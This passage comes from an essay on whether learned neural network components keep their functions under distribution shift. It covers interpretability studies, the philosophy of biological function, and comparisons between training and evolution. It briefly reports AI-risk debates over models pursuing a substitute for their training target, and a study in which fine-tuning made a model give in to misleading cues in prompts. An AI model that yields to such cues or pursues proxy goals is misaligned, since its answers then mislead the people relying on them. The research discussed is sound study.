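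Another simplification, which put all of the layer's attention on the highest-scoring position, would instead have overstated the model's reliability. It matched the original everywhere except on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where it did slightly better. Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages, mainly for predictions that depend on one exact feature of the context, such as matching a bracket. *Position* (2026) argues more generally that an interpretation should predict when a model will generalise, when it will fail, and which interventions would change that.

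The parentheses models of Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, described in the previous section, are the best example of such a prediction, because a model's attention on familiar strings indicated which rule it would follow on unfamiliar ones. The relevant attention pattern depends on how nesting works. A string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses is properly nested only if, reading from left to right, the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones. Any position where they do is a violation, such as the third symbol in "())(".

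The heads that predicted the nesting rule separated violations from other positions on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both, and they predicted the rule in both two-layer and three-layer models. The researchers got a similar result with 79 models that turn English statements into questions. On "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", some heads attended to "does", the verb that belongs at the front of the question. Models with such heads tended to form questions by grammatical structure when tested on sentences where moving the first auxiliary verb would be wrong.

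The ablations in the previous section showed that some of these heads supported the nesting rule and others hindered it. The supporting heads always attended more to violations. The hindering heads, which were far more common, attended to violations only when the last position was itself a violation, and otherwise attended to the positions that weren't violations. In the question models, ablation left behaviour essentially unchanged.

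A head that hinders the rule may still predict it, either because the head is a by-product of learning the rule or because it helped in training and malfunctions on unfamiliar strings. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues don't determine which explanation is right. They report that a quarter of the heads whose attention depended on the last position in familiar strings switched to always favouring violations in unfamiliar ones. So even the description of where a head attends didn't always hold after the shift.

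A reliable predictor is useful to someone who only wants to know whether to trust the model, whatever the predictor's causal role. But showing that the pattern is predictive requires many models trained on the same task, some that generalise and some that don't, and a hospital with one network doesn't have them. A correct prediction about the whole model is also no evidence that a particular head kept its function, unless ablating that head on the new inputs supports the same conclusion.

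### Probes and sparse features

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a property from a network's activity, such as whether a sentence is true. Probes are particularly vulnerable to distribution shift because they have their own training distribution. A probe for "disease" trained on scans from the first hospitals could learn to read the cue-reader's output, and would then fail along with the cue-reader at the new hospital.

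de Varda and colleagues tested probes under a shift in format. They trained two on Llama-3.1-8B's activity to predict whether it would get a sum in digits right, then applied them to sums in words. How strongly the model used its digit circuit was at least as good a predictor as either probe in all three languages, and it needed no labelled answers. But a much simpler measure, the model's uncertainty about its next token, did about as well as the circuit in English and clearly better in Spanish and Italian. If the goal is only to flag likely errors, it makes sense to try the simple measure first.

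Sparse autoencoders, another way to find meaningful directions, are separate networks that re-express a model's activity as a small number of active "features" chosen from a large dictionary. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues cite work showing that these features depend heavily on the data used to find them, and that features which affect behaviour on one distribution may not do so on another. They also cite a more encouraging 2025 result by Huang and colleagues, in which features with a causal role on familiar inputs predicted errors on unfamiliar inputs better than other features did. This supports checking for a causal role before relying on a probe or a feature, but the check is still needed again after the shift.

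### How many kinds of shift a claim should survive

A component that passes on one kind of shifted input may fail on another. Kang, Thukral and Kim (2026), in *Attention Function as an Intrinsic Inductive Bias*, trained language models that differed only in how their attention heads score positions. Softmax heads divide a fixed total of attention among all positions, whereas sigmoid heads score each position independently. On text like the training text, the two kinds of model had similar perplexity (lower is better), at 21.3 for softmax and 21.8 for sigmoid. They then tested the models on 15 other kinds of text. The sigmoid models did much better on scientific papers from arXiv, with a perplexity of 77 against 105, but the softmax models did better on tweets, with 134 against 153.

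This experiment shows that a difference too small to matter in training can become large after a shift, and that its direction can depend on the shift. Testing only on scientific text would have led to the opposite conclusion from testing only on tweets. However, the experimenters chose the type of head in advance, so the experiment doesn't test a learned function.

A few successful tests are weak evidence that a component keeps its function across settings. Suppose the function persists in only 47% of the settings where people will use a system. If a researcher tests four of these settings at random, the component has about a 5% chance ($0.47^4$) of passing in all four. By the usual 5% standard, four passes out of four are therefore just about compatible with failure in more than half of all settings, and fifteen out of fifteen with failure in 18%. Researchers rarely choose settings at random,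 and relying on whatever datasets are available makes the true uncertainty larger.

There is no set number of shifts to test, and their variety matters more than their number. A claim about a component's function should hold under each kind of change that deployment is likely to bring: inputs that were rare in training, inputs that were absent, cues whose relationship to the answer has changed, and new instructions or answer formats if users will supply them. It should also hold under at least one shift for which the rival functions make different predictions. A claim that has passed only some of these tests can still be useful if it specifies which ones, as in "These heads carry the effect of the count when the numbers or the wording change, but not reliably when the order does."

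For the X-ray network, testing at ten more hospitals with the old stamping habit would add very little evidence. Testing at a hospital that stamps healthy patients' X-rays would show whether the component's contribution depends on that habit. A hospital that prints initials in the corner would show whether the component detects stamps or any dark mark, and one that uses no stamps would show how well the rest of the network performs without the cue. Before looking at any results, the researcher should write down what the component should do at each hospital and how large a drop in its contribution would count as failure.

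## Deciding what went wrong when the component fails

When a test at a new site shows that a component no longer helps, the component itself is rarely broken. If the weights are frozen, it can break only if something damages the file, such as a careless conversion to lower numerical precision. Running the original file on the same inputs will show whether this happened. If the file is intact, five explanations remain, and they need different repairs.

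| What went wrong | Observation that marks it | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The measuring tool failed | Refitting the tool on deployment inputs changes the result, although the network is the same | The tool |
| The inputs lack what the component needs | Putting it back restores the component's contribution | The inputs, or the choice of sites |
| The component's output has left the range that later parts can use | The output lies outside its training range, and moving it back restores the contribution | The scale of the output, or the later parts |
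| Other parts now use the output differently | The output is ordinary, but its effect returns when the other parts' activity comes from a training input | The other parts |
| People have changed what the system is for | Scoring the same answers by the old standard restores the contribution | The use, or the training objective |

Checking the tool first makes sense because the checks in the next three rows depend on it. Several explanations can be true at once. For example, if a component has lost 85 points of contribution and restoring the inputs recovers 60, the other 25 still need explaining.

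### When the measuring tool fails

The dictionaries that sparse autoencoders learn are a good example of a tool that can fail. An encoder turns the model's activity $h$ at some layer into a list $z$ of feature strengths, most of them zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activity by adding up one direction per feature:

$$\hat{h} = Wz + b$$

The columns of $W$ are the directions that make up the dictionary. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that a dictionary can become misleading on unfamiliar inputs, because the model's activity then lies mostly along directions the dictionary didn't learn.

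In a toy case, activity on training inputs always lies along one axis, and the dictionary contains only that axis. If activity on new inputs lies at an angle $\theta$ to it, the dictionary misses a share $\sin^2\theta$ of the activity's squared length, which is 25% at 30° and 75% at 60°. Lim and colleagues measure the mismatch in general by

$$\Delta = \lVert \Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{dict}} \rVert_F$$

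where $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ projects onto the directions the model uses most on the new inputs and $\Pi_{\text{dict}}$ onto the main directions of the dictionary. In the toy case the share missed is exactly $\Delta^2/2$. They prove that in general the avoidable part of the loss lies between two fixed multiples of $\Delta^2$, provided the model's main directions on the new inputs stand out clearly from the rest.

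Their remedy adjusts the decoder to about 2,000 samples of activity on the new inputs, without any labels. It leaves the encoder alone, so each input still activates the same features with the same strengths. In one case study, they took a prompt on which GPT-2 Small predicts "American" and selected three features. For each feature $i$, they calculated $a_i(t)$, the amount it directly adds to the logit of a token $t$, and compared 20 nationality words with 10 unrelated ones:

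$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{3}\left(\text{mean}_{\text{nationality}}\, a_i(t) - \text{mean}_{\text{unrelated}}\, a_i(t)\right)$$

A positive score means the features push the model towards nationality words. The original dictionary gave a score of −0.55 and the adapted one gave +1.39. A researcher who used only the original dictionary might have reported that these features now worked against the right answer, although the model was the same in both measurements.

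The change of sign doesn't by itself show which dictionary is right, since refitting can introduce errors too. Ablation gives better evidence. On prompts designed to provoke false statements, removing the top 32 features lowered GPT-2's logits more with the adapted dictionary than with the original (a normalised score of 0.963 against 0.737). But when Lim and colleagues rotated the dictionary to match the new directions without refitting it, the score fell to 0.44, so a closer geometric match doesn't guarantee a better dictionary. The case study is also small, with three selected features on one prompt and a second example about first names.

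### Inputs, outputs, partners and purposes

A component deep in a network can lack information because the deployment input doesn't contain it or because earlier parts of the network fail to extract it. To find out which, a researcher can first edit the raw input, for example by adding the missing mark to a scan. The researcher can then replace the numbers that reach the component with those from a matched training example. If only the replacement restores the component's contribution, the earlier parts failed to extract the information.

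An output that leaves its usual range can do harm even when the component has detected exactly what it should. Suppose that later parts respond to a component's output $x$ by

$$r(x) = \max(0,\, x-2) - 2\max(0,\, x-5)$$

and that $x$ never exceeded 5 in training. The second term was then always zero, so no training example had any influence on the −2 in front of it. At $x = 5$ the response is 3. In deployment, an unusually clear case produces $x = 9$, and the response is $7 - 8 = -1$, so the strongest evidence the component has ever supplied counts against the right answer. Capping the output at 5 brings the response back to 3.

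When the component's output is within its usual range, the fault may lie in the other parts. In the earlier example of a neuron that switches on above 10, the other parts supplied only 3 in deployment instead of 7. Patching the 7 back in switches the neuron on again. *Context and Neural Function*, an essay on the brain, distinguishes the competence to perform a function from its performance, because a brain region might be competent to do several things in every context but do only one of them, or none, in a given context. In these terms, the component is still competent to perform its function, but the context prevents it from doing so.

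A change of purpose is different because no experiment on the network can reveal it. Millikan's example in *Biofunctions* (2002) is a washing machine, whose designers meant it to stand upright on a fairly level floor, run on about 110 volts and receive clothes with a reasonable amount of dirt. Hot water poured from a bucket was an intended input for machines of the 1920s but isn't for modern ones. Nobody could work out such limits from the machine's physical parts alone, or tell from a content filter's weights that the platform rewrote its rules last month. An investigator would have to ask the platform, then score the filter's decisions by the old rules to see whether it still does the old job as well as before.

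### Normal conditions and appropriate situations

To call something a malfunction, we need a standard for when it should have worked. Millikan shows that the usual standard, "under normal conditions", is hard to define. Normal conditions can't be those under which the thing works properly, because "properly" is what we are trying to explain. They can't be average conditions either. If someone threw every mouse but one into outer space, the average mouse would be in a vacuum, and the remaining mouse's main disposition under "normal" conditions would be to explode. They also can't be the best possible conditions, because for a mouse those include a world without cats.

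Millikan defines Normal conditions historically, as those that were present when an item's ancestors performed the function and that help explain how they did so. For a learned component, these are the conditions on the training inputs where its output lowered the loss. So the cue-reader was already outside Normal conditions on the 5% of training scans where the stamp and the diagnosis disagreed.

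But a new kind of input isn't necessarily outside Normal conditions. In *Biofunctions*, Millikan argues that we should describe a function by the most general principle that explains its success. The balance organs in our ears evolved under the earth's gravity, but they work by the same principle on the moon, so an astronaut there isn't using them for something new. Elliott Sober's example is a population of fruit flies that evolve thicker skins under heat stress. The skins would also protect them from cold, so their function is insulation, not just protection from heat. Similarly, an induction head that copies random tokens is working by the same principle as before, because the text is strange but still contains the earlier occurrence that the head needs.

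Outside Normal conditions, items may fail, in Millikan's words, "through no abnormality of their own". Justin Garson and Gualtiero Piccinini draw a similar distinction but rely much less on history. *Functions Must Be Performed at Appropriate Rates in Appropriate Situations* (2014) defines a function as a non-negligible contribution to survival or inclusive fitness (roughly, reproductive success including that of relatives). Appropriate situations are the typical ones in which a trait makes this contribution, and appropriate rates are those at which the contribution is adequate. Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, define a malfunction as a failure to perform at an appropriate rate in an appropriate situation. For example, digestion that slows during hard exercise is not malfunctioning, because the muscles need the blood more.

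Under the goal-contribution account without the reference to situations, the cue-reader malfunctions at the new hospital if copies elsewhere regularly help. Adding the reference means that the component still fails there but does not malfunction, because a hospital where stamps mean the opposite is not an appropriate situation.

Under this definition, whether a situation is appropriate depends on what the *type* of trait contributes there, so we can't excuse every failure by calling the situation inappropriate. A diseased heart malfunctions because healthy hearts pump well in the same body at rest. Intact copies of a frozen network all compute the same thing, so a copy can malfunction in this sense only if it differs from the others. Suppose that, on an ordinary training input, a bad conversion halves the component's signal from 4 to 2. The other parts add 7, so the total is 9, and the neuron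 that needs more than 10 stays off. This copy malfunctions because it performs at too low a rate in a situation where the others succeed.

### Insects at artificial light

Insects circling a lamp show how a sound mechanism can fail in the wrong surroundings. Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024), in *Why flying insects gather at artificial light*, filmed insects in three dimensions and found that they turn their backs to the lamp and rarely fly straight at it. Most flying insects tilt their backs towards the brightest thing they can see, which keeps them upright in the wild because the sky is brighter than the ground even at night. Near a lamp, the same reflex makes them circle it, climb until they stall, or flip over and crash.

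The team scored the direction of tilt from −1 (away from the lamp) to 1 (towards it). Common darter dragonflies scored 0.84 near a lamp and 0.17 in darkness. When the researchers switched between two lamps, 25 of the 37 insects that moved to the new lamp reversed the direction of their circling. This counts against another popular explanation, that insects mistake the lamp for the moon and steer by it, because they should then keep the lamp on the same side of the body.

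The best evidence that the reflex is sound comes from changing the light. When an ultraviolet lamp shone down onto a white sheet on the ground, insects tumbled out of the air. When the lamp shone up onto a sheet stretched overhead, creating a glowing canopy like the sky, they flew normally underneath. The median flight path was 3.21 times the straight-line distance covered when insects flew near a bare lamp, but only 1.21 times that distance under the canopy. This is the "put it back" test from the table, since the canopy restored what the reflex needs without changing the insects.

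Fabian and colleagues also found exceptions. Oleander hawkmoths in the laboratory and wild vinegar flies flew over the lamps undisturbed, for unknown reasons. The experiments covered only short distances, so they don't show what brings insects to a lamp from far away.

### Choosing the repair

An insect without the reflex would no longer circle lamps, but it would also lose a good guide to which way is up on every dark night. Shielding the lamp is a better repair. Removing a sound component from a network has the same kind of cost. Suppose 80% of the hospitals that use the X-ray network stamp as the training hospitals did and 20% stamp the opposite way, all with equal numbers of scans:

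| Repair | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| Remove the cue-reader everywhere | 50% |
| Remove it only where stamps mean the opposite | 86% |
| Reverse its signal only where stamps mean the opposite | 94% |

If someone concluded from the results at the new hospital that the component was broken and deleted it from every copy, average accuracy would fall by 28 points.

Changing the inputs can also raise accuracy without giving the hospital an independent diagnosis. Covering the stamps at the new hospital raises accuracy there from 10% to 50%, as removal does, but the cue-reader then signals "no" for every scan, so the network misses every sick patient. Asking the staff to adopt the old stamping habit would raise accuracy to 95%, but only because the network's output would reproduce their own suspicions. Reversing the signal has the same weakness and would fail again if the habit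 changed. To get an independent diagnosis, the hospital has to change the component by training the network further on scans whose stamps are missing or uninformative.

### When training continues

Further training changes the weights, so a component may no longer map inputs to outputs in the same way, and the table alone isn't enough to diagnose the failure. The researcher first has to compare the component's outputs on identical inputs before and after that training. If the outputs are the same, any new role must come from changes elsewhere in the network. If they differ, the training may have replaced the component with a new one in the same position.

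Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, call a feature an adaptation only if natural selection built it for its current role. They call it an exaptation if it evolved for another use, or for none, and organisms later co-opted it for its current role. On one hypothesis, feathers first kept the ancestors of birds warm, then helped them catch insects, and only later let them fly. The black heron of Africa spreads its wings over shallow water to make shade in which it can see fish. The wing is an exaptation for shading, but the posture, which seems to have a genetic basis, is an adaptation for fishing. Gould and Vrba use "function" only for what an adaptation does, and call the uses of an exaptation its "effects".

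The heron also illustrates how fine-tuning can leave an old component unchanged and train the parts around it to use it. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a likely case involving backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and returns to an earlier point. The researchers identified a direction in the activity of the base model Llama-3.1-8B. Adding it to the activity of a version fine-tuned for reasoning reliably caused backtracking, but adding it to the base model didn't. The direction therefore existed before fine-tuning, which changed how the rest of the network responded to it. Ward and colleagues say the direction only partly drives backtracking, and they suspect that several directions work together. The experiment also doesn't show what the direction did in the base model, if anything, but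 an exaptation doesn't need an earlier function.

Whether backtracking is now the direction's *function* depends on how recent the relevant selection has to be. For Gould and Vrba, backtracking is only an effect of the co-opted direction. Godfrey-Smith's recent-history account counts only recent selection, so backtracking is the direction's function if the fine-tuning kept the direction because it produces backtracking. Schwartz (1999), in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, gives reasons for counting only recent selection. We know little about what selection favoured long ago, and it may have favoured something quite different from what the trait does now. An account without a time limit would also give functions to vestigial traits, which biologists regard as the clearest examples of traits without functions.

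Schwartz then objects that selection may not have recently favoured a useful trait for its current use. The trait may not have varied, which selection requires, or selection may have maintained it for another reason. Biologists studied a mouse gene called *Syk* for its role in immune cells, but most mice without it died before or just after birth, apparently because their blood vessels developed badly. Selection may therefore preserve the gene for its role in the embryo, regardless of its role in immunity. Schwartz proposes that a trait has the function F if selection favoured it for F at some time, perhaps long ago, and it has recently contributed to survival and reproduction by doing F.

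For networks, Schwartz's version is easier to test than Godfrey-Smith's because it also covers components whose weights didn't change during fine-tuning. A test only has to show that earlier training selected the component for F and that ablating it now hurts performance on the fine-tuning data because F is missing.

Paul Griffiths offers a compromise that counts cases where selection *would* have maintained the trait if the usual mutations had occurred. A researcher can test this by producing the mutation. In the simplified model of the cue-reader, the weight on its signal settled at 0.90. If someone lowers the weight to 0.50 and continues training on the original scans with a step size of 0.01, it rises back to about 0.75 within 100 steps, so training is maintaining it. On data without stamped scans, the weight would stay at 0.50, just as it stayed at 0.90 in the earlier case.

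Sometimes a component barely changes when the training data does. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) examined a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters, trained for 17,600 steps on web text from FineWeb and then for 8,000 more on web text from OpenWebText. Xu counted an attention head as part of the induction circuit if it attended to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence at least 50 times as strongly as evenly spread attention would. Five of the model's 144 heads met this threshold before the switch. The same five, and no others, met it at the end of training, and the strength of their preference had hardly changed.

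Xu points out that both collections are English web text, that the second phase was short (about half a billion tokens) and that the model was already well trained when the data changed. Code, other languages or a longer second phase might have moved the circuit. Xu also compared only where the heads attend and how varied their outputs are. Ablating heads at the end of the FineWeb phase showed that three of the five mattered individually for predicting repeated tokens, but Xu did not repeat the ablation after the switch. The result is therefore good evidence that the heads behaved the same way after the switch, but weaker evidence that they still contributed to those predictions.

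Fine-tuning can also make a model start using an existing component when none of the examples seem to call for it. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studies models that change their answer to a question when the prompt contains a misleading cue. Fine-tuning the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on only 200 general assistant-style examples, none with such a cue, made it give in to cues most of the time. The researchers had already identified eight attention heads in a different fine-tuned version of the model. In three models tuned on separate draws of 200 examples, they replaced the outputs of those heads with the outputs the same heads produced when the question had no cue. This reversed 54%, 69% and 73% of the changed answers, while doing the same with random sets of eight heads reversed at most 3%. A developer who rechecked the heads only on inputs like the fine-tuning examples would have missed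 this effect, because none of those examples contained a cue.

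## What the comparisons with organisms, tools and grammar leave out

People who compare a network component to an organ, a tool or a grammatical subject are likely to expect it to keep its function when its inputs change. A heart keeps pumping when its owner moves to another country, a hammer drives nails in any workshop, and "the dog" can be the subject of a sentence nobody has said before. Whether it is reasonable to expect the same of a component depends on what makes these things reliable and whether a trained network has anything similar.

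Reydon (2025), in *The Scope of Evolutionary Thinking*, offers a standard for checking such comparisons. Fields from economics to quantum physics have borrowed from evolutionary theory, usually in a "flattened" version that omits much of the biology. Reydon treats a likeness between two processes as only a starting point. Anyone who applies an explanation from one field to another must show that the kinds of things in the two fields are similar enough for it to work in both. Reydon also suggests that evolutionary approaches share an interest in forms that human design doesn't fully explain. Learned components fit that description, which may be why the comparison with evolution is tempting.

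### Gradient descent and natural selection

Richard Lewontin's standard account of natural selection has three conditions: individuals in a population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. If finches with long beaks have more offspring, and those offspring also have long beaks, long beaks become more common.

Training usually changes the weights $\theta$ of a single network, by the rule

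$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

where $\nabla L$ lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased, and $\eta$ is a small step size.

Little in this formula corresponds to natural selection among finches. The formula updates a single network, which has no offspring. A finch gets one result for its whole body, the number of its young, whereas the formula gives every weight its own correction, or a billion corrections per step for a network with a billion weights. Natural selection also works only on variants that mutation has produced, whereas the gradient indicates which small changes would help before they are made.

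These differences make some claims about training history easier to support than claims about evolution. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can record every weight, gradient and loss value during training. They can also repeat the training with one thing changed. A biologist who wants to know what feathers were first for has no such record and cannot rerun their evolution.

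Some authors still describe training as a kind of selection. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats the random starting weights as abundant variation and gradient descent as amplifying the useful patterns in it. *What are Neural Networks made of?* (2019) adds that the process can build on itself. Once training has strengthened a useful feature, it can also strengthen random combinations that include that feature, which were only noise before.

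But gradient descent also changes the components themselves. Training can make a neuron that responded faintly to stamps respond strongly, whereas natural selection changes how many finches have long beaks without lengthening any finch's beak.

A mathematical result narrows the gap between the two processes. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) considers a single network whose weights undergo small random mutations. Mutations that lower the loss always stay, and those that raise it stay with a probability that falls as the rise gets larger. For very small mutations, the average change in a weight $w$ is

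$$-\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical size of a mutation and $\beta$ measures how strictly the process rejects harmful ones. This is the gradient descent rule with $\eta = \beta\sigma^2/2$. (The 2 is there because about half of all small mutations raise the loss, and only those face rejection.) Blind trial and error can therefore follow the same average path as a computed gradient, with some noise added, and it doesn't need a population to do so.

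### Selection, learning or neither

A researcher who says that training kept a component because it lowered the loss may be making a claim about selection, depending on how many of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection one requires.

*Learning and Selection* (2008) argues that selection requires repeated cycles of copying, in which some items leave more copies than others because of how they interact with their environment. A pigeon that learns to peck a button for food seems to qualify, since pecks that bring food lead to more pecks, but many other kinds of learning don't. A copy must at least share properties with the original, exist because of it, and owe some of those properties to it. The network after a training step arguably meets these conditions as a copy of the network before it. But each version has exactly one successor, so no version leaves more copies than another, and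 by this standard training a single network isn't selection. Developers do select when they train several networks and release the best one, but they choose among whole networks, so the one they release keeps its useless components as well as its useful ones.

*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) requires much less: random variation, states that last for different lengths of time, and enough continuity for each state to resemble the one before. One of Arthur's examples is a combination lock with 23 wheels, each with 26 letters. At one random guess per second, finding a particular phrase would take about $10^{25}$ years. If each correct letter stays in place once found, it would take about ten minutes, even with one lock and no copying.

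Arthur counts network training as cumulative selection, because weights change quickly when the loss is far from its minimum and slowly when it is close. Arthur accepts the objection that the variation isn't random, since the gradient steers it, and compares training to selective breeding.

A more serious problem is that Arthur defines an adaptation as whatever makes a state last longer. Suppose a neuron outputs zero for every training input because its total input is always negative. Its gradient is then zero too, so the plain update rule never changes its incoming weights. Those weights last as long as any in the network, even though the neuron contributes nothing during training.

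Garson's retention account avoids this problem because it requires that the item's activity *caused* it to outlast its competitors. Garson now also requires that members of a population affect each other by using a common resource, as animals do at a drinking pool. This addition is meant to exclude rocks in a tumbler, which wear each other down without gaining anything.

Components arguably share such a resource, namely the error that training has yet to correct. In the earlier example of a network that received a strong property of a scan as $3x$ and a weak one as $x$, the remaining error is $r = 1 - 3w_1 - w_2$, and each step changes the weights by

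$$\Delta w_1 = 3\eta r, \qquad \Delta w_2 = \eta r$$

Starting from zero, $w_2$ stops at 0.1 instead of rising to 1, as it would have without the strong property, because the first weight corrects error that $w_2$ would otherwise have corrected. So components can meet Garson's condition, although they compete more for influence than for survival, since training rarely deletes the one with less influence.

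Other philosophers don't think function requires a population. On one view, an output can have a function simply because learning from feedback made the system disposed to produce it. In *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, Garson and Papineau discuss extending the idea of selection to conditioning as well as to nerve connections.

Retention under feedback seems to be enough to give a component a selected-effect function, because what the component did explains why it is there. Calling this process learning instead of selection makes no difference to deployment, since the feedback came only from training inputs either way.

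### By-products that matter later

Biologists don't assume that every inherited trait has a function. In *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023) give examples of traits without one: the redness of heart muscle, the varied shapes of human ears, and "silent" mutations, which don't alter the protein but spread because they sit inside a useful gene. Training a network also leaves by-products, and some that never affected the loss can still determine what the network does on new inputs.

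In the two-property network, every training step moves the weights $(w_1, w_2)$ in the direction $(3, 1)$. Training never changes the component of the random starting weights perpendicular to that direction, so the final weights depend on the starting ones.

| Starting weights | Weights after training | Output for a sick patient in training | Output when the strong property indicates disease and the weak one doesn't |
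|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.3, 0.1) | 1 | 0.8 |
| (−0.3, 0.9) | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |

In the second row, the starting weights cancel out on every training scan, because $3 \times (-0.3) + 0.9 = 0$, so they never reduced the loss and training never removed them. But they reverse the answer when the two properties disagree. On the history account, these weights have no function, so even a complete list of the functions that training gave to a network's components could fail to predict how the network behaves after a shift.

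Other by-products are side effects of something useful. Elber-Dorozko, in *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, discusses them in connection with the common research method of training a network on a task and comparing its activity with a brain's. In one well-known case, a network trained to classify objects predicted 48.5% of the variation in the responses of individual neurons in a high-level visual area of monkeys' brains, about twice as much as models not optimised for the task.

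Elber-Dorozko argues that we need evidence that evolution or learning optimised the brain for a particular task before concluding that the brain does the task in the same way as a model, and would therefore cope with the same new images. For example, a scientist who had never seen a light bulb might notice its heat and propose a radiator as a model of it. Both warm up when connected to electricity, but the bulb's heat is a side effect of producing light.

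The distinction between function and side effect matters for persistence because improving how something performs its function can remove a side effect. An LED bulb gives the same light as an incandescent bulb with much less heat. Similarly, fine-tuning could remove a component's side effect and leave intact everything that training rewarded. A researcher who had mistaken the side effect for the function would then report that the component had lost its function.

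### What training selects for

People who worry about advanced AI have long argued over whether human evolution shows what to expect from training. *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue by Zack Davis, presents both sides. The pessimist argues that evolution optimised humans only to pass on their genes, yet the concept of genetic fitness appears nowhere in human motivation, so optimising a system for a target evidently doesn't make the system pursue it.

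The optimist replies that "fitness" only summarises what evolution favoured, such as mating, hunting, making allies and avoiding disease, and that human motives match those things much more closely than they match fitness. The optimist adds that evolution gives sparse feedback, whereas developers can supply the expected output for billions of inputs, which leaves less room for a component to learn an odd substitute for its intended function.

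In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes argues that evolution is the wrong comparison for training, which he likens to a person's learning within a lifetime. He compares the genome to the code that developers write, and evolution to at most an automated search over a few settings in that code. He still expects surprises. Someone who designed human drives to suit life in Africa 100,000 years ago would hardly have foreseen ice cream and video games, which appeal to those drives more directly than anything available then.

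What a single component learns depends on whether the feedback covers inputs on which rival functions disagree. The cue-reader was trained with the right answer for every scan but still became a stamp detector, and a million more scans from the same hospitals would not have changed that. Human evolution is evidence that optimisation *can* favour a substitute for its target, but it is one case, produced by a different process, so it is very weak evidence of how often training does so.

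### No self-maintenance in deployment

A living animal's heart is probably working, because an animal whose heart stops soon dies. García-Valdecasas and Deacon base an account of function on this kind of dependence. They define a part's function as the work it does, moment by moment, to keep the organism from breaking down, such as producing heat as fast as the skin loses it. In their view, natural selection passively filters organisms that already have working parts.

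A deployed network does nothing to maintain itself. Technicians and power companies keep the servers running, and the X-ray network runs as smoothly at 10% accuracy as at 95%. On this account, its components either have no functions or have them only as parts of a larger system that maintains itself, such as the company that sells the network. The second option oddly implies that a component that impressed buyers and misdiagnosed patients could have the function of doing both, as long as the product kept selling.

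Two other inferences from biology fail in deployment because the weights are frozen. Fish that live in dark caves lose their sight over many generations, so a fish with good eyes probably had recent ancestors that used theirs. A pigeon that no longer gets food for pecking a button eventually stops, so a pigeon that keeps pecking probably still gets food. Frozen weights don't deteriorate from disuse or adjust when their output stops helping.

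The philosopher Rosa Cao describes a "synchronic" proposal, on which functions are what traits are under selection pressure to do, whatever their history. Read literally, it gives a frozen component no function, because nothing is putting pressure on it. But a researcher can calculate the pressure that further training *would* apply. In the simplified cue-reader, the weight on the signal settled at 0.90 and the new hospital's agreement figure was −0.80, so the first training step there would change the weight by

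$$\eta\,(-0.80 - 0.90) = -1.70\,\eta$$

The change is negative, so training on this hospital's scans would begin to undo what the earlier training built. A hospital could check for this before relying on the component. It would need a sample of scans with known diagnoses, but it wouldn't have to modify the network.

### Tools have designers who know the parts

The maker of a hammer knows what the handle is for and roughly how much force that kind of wood can take, and can therefore state limits that nobody has tested on that particular hammer. People rarely know enough about a learned component to state such limits for it, even if they agree that the whole network has an intended use.

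Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to complicated interactions among the architecture, data, objective and learning rule. A hammer maker knows what the handle is for, but even a complete record of training doesn't include comparable knowledge about a learned component.

The comparison with tools works better for the parts that developers designed. In Davis's dialogue, the optimist mentions residual connections, which let information skip some layers of a network. Researchers know why these help. Very deep networks are hard to train, and shorter paths make the gradients less volatile. The pessimist answers that such tricks make training more efficient without explaining what the trained network does. Both points seem right, because designers can state the function of the connection but not of the weights on either side of it.

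Toolmakers also build parts that work independently, so a carpenter can fit a new hammer handle and expect the head to behave as before. In a network, training adjusts later parts to whatever the component supplies. That is how, in the example given earlier, a signal stronger than any in training could count against the right answer. Testing a component on its own therefore gives much less assurance than testing a hammer handle on its own.

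A tool's design also determines what counts as misuse. García-Valdecasas and Deacon use the example of a screwdriver, which can pry open a paint can although its designers made it for screws. If it bends while prying, nobody concludes that it was a bad screwdriver. No designer specified a use for the cue-reader, so its design doesn't determine whether using it at the new hospital was misuse. Whoever deploys the network has to set limits on its use, and needs evidence from tests to do so.

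### Grammar has speakers

An English speaker who hears "The blim quorped the cat" knows that "the blim" is the subject, although "blim" and "quorped" mean nothing. The role of subject carries over to new sentences because speakers' judgements already cover them. Those judgements differ between communities, so "the car needs washed" is fine in Pittsburgh but odd in London. Within a community, though, nobody has to choose a standard before deciding whether a new sentence is well formed.

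For a network, someone has to choose the measure of success, and the choice can determine whether a component helps or harms. Suppose a component makes an X-ray network readier to answer "yes". A hospital tests the network on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are sick:

| | With the component | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients found | 90 | 60 |
| False alarms | 90 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 94% |
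| Total cost, if a missed patient costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1 | 190 | 420 |

The component does harm when judged by accuracy but is very useful when judged by cost. If the hospital switched measures, the component would seem to gain or lose a function even though the patients and weights were the same.

Language models are a closer match to grammar, since they learn from text written by speakers. But pre-training rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, which isn't always what they would accept as correct. On text by careless typists, a component that makes "of" more likely after "could" may lower the loss, although many of those typists would correct "could of" if someone pointed it out.

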